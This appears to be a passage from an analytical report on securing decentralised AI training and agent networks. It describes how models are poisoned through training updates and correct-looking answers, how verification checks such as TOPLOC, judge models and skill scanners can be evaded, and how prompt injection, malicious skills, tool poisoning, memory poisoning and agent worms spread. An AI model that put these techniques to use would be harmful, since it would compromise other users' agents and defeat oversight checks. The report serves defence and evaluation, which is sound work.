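Ten weaker peers each need only 32 per cent of a strong peer's score to match its reward between them. Squaring the scores therefore deters splitting only if scores rise steeply with hardware. Splitting can also give an operator more influence over the model, since ten peers among the top 15 would supply two-thirds of every update.

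Steeper rewards would discourage splitting more, but they may also encourage miners to hoard their models. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened on another part of Bittensor, where each miner trained a whole model, with 700 million to 14 billion parameters, and the miner with the best model took the entire reward. The paper proposes paying each miner in proportion to its work, which would again raise the question of how to discourage splitting.

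During the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and Gauntlet rejected about seven of those updates. The rejected updates included poor work and suspected copies, but Lidin and colleagues don't report them separately, so the rate of cheating is unknown.

A peer could also earn a good rating and then send one very large update before the rating fell. Gauntlet scales updates so that no single one can dominate. A backdoor is harder to stop, because the validator's random samples would almost never contain the trigger. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can miss malicious behaviour.

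### Did the right model process the text?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Contributors send the text of these attempts instead of model updates, as they did for INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's 32-billion-parameter model from 2025. A contributor could save money by secretly using a smaller model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Prime Intellect uses to check which model a contributor ran.

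TOPLOC repeats the calculation and compares only the largest numbers, which rounding affects least. Requiring identical numbers doesn't work, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently.

1. Before choosing each token, the model calculates a long list of numbers called activations. Once every 32 tokens, the contributor takes the list from the last layer and finds the 128 largest values.
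2. The contributor encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, and sends it with the text.
3. The checker runs the finished text through the model that the contributor should have used. It already has every token, so it can process them all at once, much faster than generating them one by one.
4. The checker finds its own 128 largest values and compares them with the contributor's. Computers store a number as a string of digits and an exponent, as in 6.2 × 10³. The checker rejects the work if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match.

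In tests with different chips and software, honest work produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly adding an instruction to the prompt produced at least 67, even when the instruction only told the model to praise tacos. Using a different model produced at least 125. With the limit set at 38, TOPLOC accepted all the honest work and rejected all the dishonest work in these tests.

That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analysing the error statistics from some of the same tests. The hardware tests also used only 400 prompts on each of three models. Even if the limits had been fixed in advance, 1,200 trials without a false alarm would only rule out false-alarm rates above about 0.25 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

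For a model with 13 billion parameters, TOPLOC adds only 0.26 milliseconds per token for the contributor, and a check takes 81 milliseconds. A cryptographic proof of the same calculation takes 986 seconds per token, or about 23 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

A more serious gap in TOPLOC is that a contributor can let a small model write the text, then run the finished text through the large model once to get the right activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this. The same trick should work for text an attacker wrote by hand. Passing the check therefore means that the right model processed the text, but something else may have written it. TOPLOC also has trouble detecting small changes, such as slight retraining of the model or a minor edit to the prompt.

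### Settling a dispute by repeating one operation

A client who wants a whole model trained can hire two trainers for the same job and compare the results. If the results differ, the client has to find out who is wrong without redoing the training. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from the company Gensyn that narrows the dispute to a single operation.

Suppose two trainers run the same 8,000-step job, and each saves the model at 20 evenly spaced points. Both send a referee a hash of each saved model. The first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The trainers repeat those steps and each send 20 new hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps. One more round identifies a single step. In total, each trainer has repeated 420 steps, or about 5 per cent of the job.

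A single step still contains many operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The trainers send a hash for each operation, and the referee finds the first operation where their inputs match but their outputs differ. The referee performs only that operation and rejects the trainer whose output is wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the client can act as referee.

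Honest trainers must get identical results, so Gensyn wrote software that fixes the order of additions on every chip. With this software, a Llama model with about a billion parameters took around 60 per cent longer. If two trainers do the work, the client pays for roughly 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 times the ordinary amount of computing. Cryptographic proofs would require at least 10,000 times as much computing.

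Verde guarantees the right result if at least one of the trainers a client hires is honest, which is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But it still depends on distinct identities. If an attacker holds 900 of 1,000 identities and the client picks two trainers at random, both will belong to the attacker 81 per cent of the time. They can then report the same wrong result, and no dispute will arise. The client would have to hire more than 40 trainers for a 99 per cent chance of getting an honest one. It may do better to redo a random sample of the work on its own.

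### How much checking is enough?

Suppose a network re-checks a random share *s* of jobs after workers have submitted them. A worker who cheats gains *G* if nobody checks the job and forfeits a deposit *D* if somebody does. Honesty pays if

*sD* > (1 − *s*)*G*.

If the network checks 5 per cent of jobs and cheating gains $1, the deposit has to be above $19. (If a caught cheat can keep the gain, it has to be above $20.)

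This condition doesn't depend on the number of identities, because a worker with 10,000 names faces the same odds on every job as a worker with one. But each job in progress needs its own deposit. If a single $19 deposit covered 100 jobs at once, a worker who cheated on all of them would expect to gain about $95 from the unchecked jobs and lose at most $19.

The condition also assumes that checks are always right. Suppose a check catches a cheat with probability *d* and wrongly condemns an honest worker with probability *f*. Honesty then pays if

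*s*(*d* − *f*)*D* > (1 − *sd*)*G*.

With *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, the deposit has to rise to about $49. An honest worker would then lose an average of 24 cents per job to wrongful penalties, which is a lot if cheating saves only a dollar. If *d* and *f* are equal, no deposit is large enough. Customers could deliberately make errors more common. Ong and colleagues warn that somebody might search for prompts that make honest work fail TOPLOC.

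*G* also includes anything the worker gains outside the network. If an attacker expects a backdoor in the invoice tool to divert a $20,000 payment, the deposit has to exceed $380,000. Whoever sets the deposit can estimate how much computing a lazy worker saves, but not how much a stranger could gain from a backdoor.

### Correct answers that teach bad habits

A worker can also follow the marking rules and still do harm. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, poisoned models by sending them correct answers. They attacked a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a program gives each answer a reward *r*, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's "advantage" is

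(*r* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all answers to the same question. Training makes every token in an answer with a high advantage more likely. If an attacker adds a harmful line to a correct solution, that line gets as much credit as the mathematics.

If six of 12 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only the attacker's three are right, the advantage rises to about 1.7, so poison has the most influence while honest models still get most answers wrong. If all 12 are right, the advantage is zero and the models learn nothing. An attacker who supplies every answer to a question therefore does best to make about half of them gibberish.

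The main experiments used four models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One belonged to the attacker and supplied a quarter of the answers. The other three learned from all four models' answers.

| Attack | Effect on honest models without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the phrase "Hail to the Thief" | In nearly all answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
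| Teach that 2 + 2 = 5 | Success rate of about 90% | Failed | Attack worked until round 50, then faded |
| Load the attacker's code library | Success rate above 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Make answers needlessly long | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The token check rejects an answer if any token isn't among the model's 50 most likely at that point. This would catch much of the handwritten text that TOPLOC accepts, but it works only if everyone uses the same model. "5" apparently ranks high enough after "2 + 2 =" to pass. The long answers pass because the model did generate them. The attacker generated 80 answers per question and sent the longest of the best.

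The judge is a separate language model with 14 billion parameters that checks each answer for errors or malicious additions. In a separate test, it let through under 4 per cent of the poisoned solutions but rejected a quarter of the good ones. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96 per cent of the good solutions but missed the inserted phrase 37 per cent of the time. None of the attacks was designed to fool the judge, though a real attacker would probably try to.

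Reducing the attacker's share of the network helped only in some cases. When all participants answered the same questions, the inserted phrase failed to spread if the attacker's share was very low. But the false arithmetic spread almost as well with fewer attackers when participants chose their own questions, so a limit on Sybils would do little to stop that attack.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stronger check for networks where everyone has the same model. If participants use software like Gensyn's and publish the random seed behind each answer, others can reproduce the answer exactly and reject anything an attacker has edited. The network would have to assign the seeds, because otherwise an attacker could try many seeds and send the longest answer.

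### Who checks the checkers?

Validators can cheat as well. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with its own kind of AI task and up to 256 participants. Miners receive 41 per cent of each subnet's new coins, validators another 41 per cent, and the subnet's owner the rest. Bittensor combines the validators' scores into a median weighted by stake, and pays validators more if their scores are close to it.

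This rule rewards copying. Suppose three validators with equal stakes test a miner and give it 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A fourth does no testing, reads the published scores and submits their median, 0.7. Each honest validator will be some distance from the median for some miners, but the copier can match it every time. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, an official guide updated in August 2026, says that copiers who did this earned more per coin staked than any honest validator. They are epistemic Sybils in Bara's sense, since their scores add no information about the miners.

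*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) proposed hiding scores for a while after validators submit them, so that copiers see only old ones. Subnet owners can now turn this delay on. It works only if miners' performance changes during the delay, because otherwise the old scores are still accurate. *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposed a heavier penalty alongside the delay, large enough that a copier would do better to test miners or lend its stake to someone who does.

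Weighting scores by stake also gives control to whoever holds the most coins. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets would have been enough for a majority.

These shares probably exaggerate the concentration among active validators. Miners need not hold much stake, and some subnets in the data have over 10,000 wallets, so the counts presumably include many that had already left. Among validators alone, the median share of the richest 1 per cent was still 66 per cent. But one person may own several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than these figures suggest. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data stop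 the day before Bittensor changed how stake determines each subnet's share of new coins, so concentration may be different in late 2026.

They also found that miners' pay was only weakly correlated with their performance scores, at about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for pay and stake. Validators assign the performance scores, so even a strong correlation would have shown only that pay matched validators' judgments of the miners.

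Concentrated stake affected training directly. In the run that produced the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validator with the most stake published the list of the 15 peers whose updates counted. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove.

To spread control more widely, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. They calculate that this would increase the number of wallets needed for a majority, assuming owners don't move their coins. But a rich owner could regain much of the lost influence by splitting coins among several wallets, as they could if votes were based on the square root of stake. The limit of 256 places per subnet would make this harder.

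## What stops poisoned messages, skills and memories from spreading between agents?

Networks that train a model together can test a stranger's update, or limit its share of an average, before it changes the model. An agent that reads a message, a web page or the instructions for a new tool usually has nothing to average it with, and may act on it straight away.

### Why one item can be enough

A language model receives its principal's orders, the invoice it is processing and a note from another agent as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to give some parts more authority than others, but it can get this wrong. If an invoice contains a sentence worded as an order, the model may carry it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

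One bad value in 1,000 has little effect on a median. A bookkeeping agent that reads 1,000 invoices has no such protection, because it handles each invoice separately and the 999 legitimate ones don't limit what the bad one can make it do.

A large document collection gives little protection either. An agent typically reads only the few passages that best match its question, so an attacker's passages only have to rank above the honest ones, however many of those there are. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which five planted passages per question corrupted the answer 90 per cent of the time.

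Bappy and colleagues also attacked their ten-agent pipeline with text. Instructions hidden in a retrieved page got past at least two agents unnoticed in 61 to 72 per cent of runs, depending on the language model. Forged reviewer verdicts and false signals that the job was finished worked in 79 to 86 per cent. The researchers call hidden instructions the most effective attack, but by these figures they succeeded least often. Although the pipeline had a reviewer, a critic and a validator, all language models, it recovered from successful attacks at most 22 per cent of the time.

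### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Owners also install poison themselves, believing it to be useful. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, gets its skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in the three months to 22 June. A rival directory, skills.sh, listed over 1.3 million skills in October, according to Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*

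Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites an early audit of ClawHub by the security company Koi. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026) each cover several marketplaces. The largest count is from the antivirus company ESET, as reported in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

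| Count | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, in *ClawHub Security Signals* | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.33% |

The counts differ partly because they use different standards of proof. The 157 are skills whose behaviour the researchers verified, out of 4,287 that looked suspicious. Snyk's 76 is a minimum, because its staff didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the technical report on Snyk's work, adds that attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors, and that it counts each copy.

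Copies probably explain much of Koi's 12 per cent. Koi had caught a campaign, later named ClawHavoc, while it was under way. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers chose names that resembled popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. They needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish. The share of malicious listings therefore depends heavily on how often a few people upload, and a buyer would learn more from the share of downloads. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned skills and added code to steal credentials later. It reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of clones, but attackers can fake downloads too, so the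 number of victims may be much lower.

Most malicious skills rely on a fairly old trick. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86 per cent offered an innocent-looking service but first required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Unlike in older versions of the trick, the agent may do the installing. The skill presents each harmful step as part of the job the agent is trying to finish, so reading passwords looks like setting up a login.

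### Poisoned descriptions and memories

Agents that connect to tools through MCP read each tool's description before choosing which to use. *MCPTox* (2025) defines tool poisoning as hiding instructions in that description, so a poisoned tool can influence an agent that never runs it.

*MCPXKIT* (2025) tested how much tool descriptions influence which tool agents choose, running each case ten times. With the most effective description, which called the usual tool outdated and named a replacement, agents switched to the malicious tool over 80 per cent of the time. In the invoice marketplace, a seller could take a competitor's customers this way without posting any false reviews.

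Poisoned descriptions seem to have been rare in 2025, at least in one large registry. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) scanned mcp.so and identified six suspicious descriptions. It also flagged 377 servers as vulnerable, and a manual check of 41 confirmed 37. These servers aren't evidence of poisoning, because vulnerabilities usually result from carelessness.

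Many agents keep notes in files that they reread at the start of each session, so brief contact with a malicious skill or message can have a lasting effect. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions a skill writes into such a file can remain after the owner deletes the skill. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) reports that attackers were already using skills to change what an agent does the next time it starts. When the agent rereads the file, the instructions look like its own notes, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote them.

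### From one agent to the next

A poisoned message becomes a worm if it also persuades its reader to pass it on. Researchers demonstrated this with Morris II, an email that makes an AI assistant leak data and forward the same text to other assistants. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the attack also persists, because the victim agent writes the attacker's rule into its own configuration file, which it loads at every start. From then on, the agent adds the message to its replies in shared channels. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that crosses between different agent frameworks with no human involvement. Agents can also spread instructions that weren't designed to spread. In AISI's tests, later agents reused what an earlier agent had left in public.

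Whether a worm spreads depends on two numbers. Suppose each infected agent sends the message to *k* others, and each recipient obeys it with probability *p*. One infection then leads to *kp* more on average. With *k* = 20 and *p* = 0.1, the number of new infections doubles at each step and passes 1,000 at the tenth. If a filter reduces *p* to 0.04, *kp* is 0.8 and an outbreak dies out after an average of

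1 / (1 − *kp*) = 5

infections, including the first. A filter that misses two messages in five can therefore still stop an epidemic, although it would be a poor defence for any single agent.

This calculation assumes that all agents have about the same number of contacts. A marketplace's search agent might message 1,000 others, and would infect 40 of them even with the filter. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that the threshold for an epidemic falls towards zero in networks with a few very well-connected members. Limiting how many recipients one agent can reach therefore helps most at these hubs.

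When each agent rewords a worm's message before passing it on, a filter that looks for exact text will miss it. But *AgentWorm* found that rewording also degrades the instructions, which limits how far they spread.

Harm can also spread through agents that nobody has infected. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives an example in which a compromised trading agent sells and the price falls. Other agents see the lower price and sell too, for sound reasons, so checking their messages for hidden instructions would find nothing.

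### Can a group of agents outvote a liar?

If a single agent is easy to fool, a marketplace could have several agents discuss a question before anyone acts. Cui and Du (2025) attacked this kind of debate in *MAD-Spear*. Four agents answered a problem, read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds. The attacker could insert text into what one of the agents read.

The compromised agent then sent a reply made to look like replies from several agents, all confidently giving the same wrong answer. The group's accuracy fell from 100 to 27 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, and from 87 to 47 per cent on a set of logical fallacies. The debates also became much longer, averaging about three times as many tokens in one comparison. Enlarging the group to six, with one compromised member, didn't noticeably weaken the attack. These accuracies are all multiples of one fifteenth,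 which suggests that each set had very few questions, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

This was a Sybil attack inside a single message. The honest agents counted the extra opinions because answers were separated only by a line of text that anybody could type. Software that labels each message with its real sender and tells the agents how many participants there are should remove the invented participants, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to conform. Cui and Du observed that conventional models tended to follow their peers, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, relied more on their own first answers.

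Language models can fail to agree even when none of them is lying. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers within 50 rounds. Without an attacker, 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 46.6 per cent for groups of four and 33.3 per cent for groups of 16. Warning the larger of two models that liars might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. When the researchers added one to four Byzantine attackers to eight honest agents, success fell further, nearly always because the group ran out of time and rarely because it accepted a bad number.

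A simple filter can help. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest agents play a similar game. Before each agent saw the proposals, software removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest values, as a trimmed mean does. With four attackers and the default settings, 30 per cent of groups agreed without the filter and 100 per cent did with it. The filter also worked when *f* was six and there were fewer than six attackers, so a network needs only an upper limit on the number of attackers, which in an open network means limiting Sybils.

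That result is less general than it looks. The attackers were told to push towards the extremes, which trimming removes, and they didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker who stayed within the range of honest agents' values could evade it. Their test also counted agreement on any number as success, so it would have missed an attacker who quietly steered the group. Each setting had only ten runs, and both teams used models that are small by 2026 standards. Trimming also requires values that software can sort from lowest to highest, so it can't be applied to code reviews.

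### Why 100 agents can be worth two

Honest reviewers can add little to one another's opinions even when they have separate principals. Bara found this for reports on the same memo. It also happens when reviewers read different documents but run on similar models and make the same mistakes.

Let each of *n* agents make errors with variance *σ*², and let *c* be the average correlation between two agents' errors. The variance of the group's average error is

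(*σ*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

For *m* independent agents, it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

With *c* = 0.5, 100 agents are worth 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*c*.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured *c* for nine models from seven families, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek models. In the main test, the models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right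 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable but less popular readings of ambiguous sentences. But when Kohli also had the panel pick the better of two answers to a question, the panel was again worth about two votes.

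Better models don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on a similar task.

| Judges | Number | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
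| Six leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from competing companies, yet they share more of their errors than the small ones do. If two judges are each wrong with probability *p*, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + *cp*(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.08 and *c* = 0.56, both judges err in 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.64 per cent if they were independent. The second judge therefore catches about two in five of the first judge's errors, whereas an independent one would catch 92 per cent.

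The formula doesn't account for accuracy. In the table, the ten small models have more independent information than the three leading ones but are far less accurate. The effective number is a guide to how much confidence agreement deserves, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how well a majority vote will do. Agreement may deserve even less confidence under attack, because the correlations were measured on ordinary questions and an attacker can search for a text that fools every judge at once.

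### Reviewing skills before people install them

ClawHub and skills.sh both run several automatic scanners over their listings. Xiong and Zhang compared three of ClawHub's scanners with two people experienced in software security, who reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanner based on a language model caught 61 per cent of the skills that the reviewers considered worth flagging, and wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the rest. The other two caught 22 and 25 per cent. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged about 24 per cent. The reviewers were looking for any concern that deserved a human look, which is a much broader standard than malice. The skills came from a pool of only 276 whose files could be matched exactly.

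*MalSkillBench* reports that one scanner, Snyk Agent Scan, missed 2,814 of roughly 3,950 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 82 of about 4,000 harmless ones. If one skill in 300 on ClawHub were malicious, as in ESET's count, about 217 of its 65,175 listings would be malicious. At these rates, the scanner would find 62 of them and also flag about 1,340 harmless skills. Reviewing every flagged skill for 15 minutes would take about 350 hours, which is feasible, but the 155 malicious skills that the scanner missed would remain.

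Using more scanners finds more risks but leaves more skills for people to review. Gao and colleagues compared four scanners' reports on 386 skills and found that 80 per cent of the risks appeared in only one scanner's reports. On ClawHub, at least one of three scanners had flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. Reviewing all the flagged skills by hand would take about 6,000 hours.

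Attackers can also test a skill against the scanners before they publish it. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a harmless test skill that got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by its makers' count, reached 26,000 agents. Unit 42, a security research group, found five malicious skills still available on ClawHub between February and May, after the registry had added new scanning. ClawHub removed them once it knew about them. User feedback doesn't make up for what scanners miss, since 78 per cent of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

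A clean review covers only the version reviewed. ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* warns that a developer can turn a skill malicious for a day and then change it back. If the registry signs a hash of the reviewed files and the agent refuses anything with a different hash, a silent update won't run, but genuine fixes also have to wait for another review. Naming the publisher helps less, because over 99 per cent of ClawHub listings already name one, and in ClawHavoc the named publishers were the attackers.

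### Limiting what poison can do

Permissions can stop an attack even when nobody recognises it. If the invoice tool can read only one folder and can't contact outside servers, a hidden instruction to send the buyer's other files elsewhere will fail even if the agent tries to follow it. Permissions also protect against honest mistakes. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) stresses that a well-meant skill can be dangerous because it grants the agent too much authority.

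Many skills request broad permissions. In *After the Party*, 58 per cent of readable skills contained text suggesting that they run system commands, and 57 per cent contained text suggesting that they use the network. These figures come from matching patterns in the text, so some of those skills may need neither. A user who has to approve each request separately will soon approve them all without reading. Permissions also can't stop a tool from doing its permitted job badly. The invoice tool is supposed to report a bank account number, and restricting its access to files or servers won't prevent it from reporting the wrong one.

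An agent can get similar protection against malicious text by keeping data apart from instructions. For example, one model, with no access to tools, reads an incoming invoice and fills in a form with fields for the amount, date and account. Ordinary software checks that each field has the right format. A second model, which can make payments, sees only the form, which has no field that could carry an order hidden in the invoice. This protection is much stronger than telling a model to ignore orders in messages, but it requires an extra model call and works only for jobs that fit a form. A free-text field such as "comments" would let hidden orders through again, and agents that negotiate with one another need free text.

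Quarantine gives defenders time to check new skills and memories before agents rely on them. A marketplace can run a new skill on an isolated machine with fake passwords and watch what it does. This takes computing time and delays honest sellers, and a skill that waits a month before doing harm or detects the test will pass. An agent can also record which skill or message each note in its memory came from, and keep notes from strangers out of later sessions until something confirms them. If the owner removes a poisoned skill, the software can use these records to delete every note that came from it. Without them, the owner has to read all the notes or erase them all.

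### Would different models help?

The usual advice for reducing shared errors is to mix models, and figures from Hossain and colleagues partly support it. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But the three best models alone reached 93.3 per cent. On a second set of questions, about which answers were safer, the mixed group did best, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for the three. Whether mixing models is worthwhile depends on the task, and a marketplace would need some questions with known answers to find out.

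The evidence that diversity protects against deliberate attacks is weaker. Cui and Du found that groups with two kinds of model solved mathematics problems much better than groups with one, but the mixed groups included a stronger model. Under attack, their mixed group lost 40 percentage points on the logical fallacies, while a group using only one older model lost 16. This gives no sign that diversity protects a group, though the groups differed in too many ways to show that it hurts. Bappy and colleagues ran each of their attacks on pipelines built from three companies' models, and every attack succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on all of them.

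A second check may work better if it doesn't use a language model. For example, a short program can compare the account number on each invoice with the one the supplier used last time and hold the payment if they differ. Nothing written on the invoice can make the program skip this comparison. The program will hold some legitimate payments when suppliers change banks, and somebody will have to telephone those suppliers.
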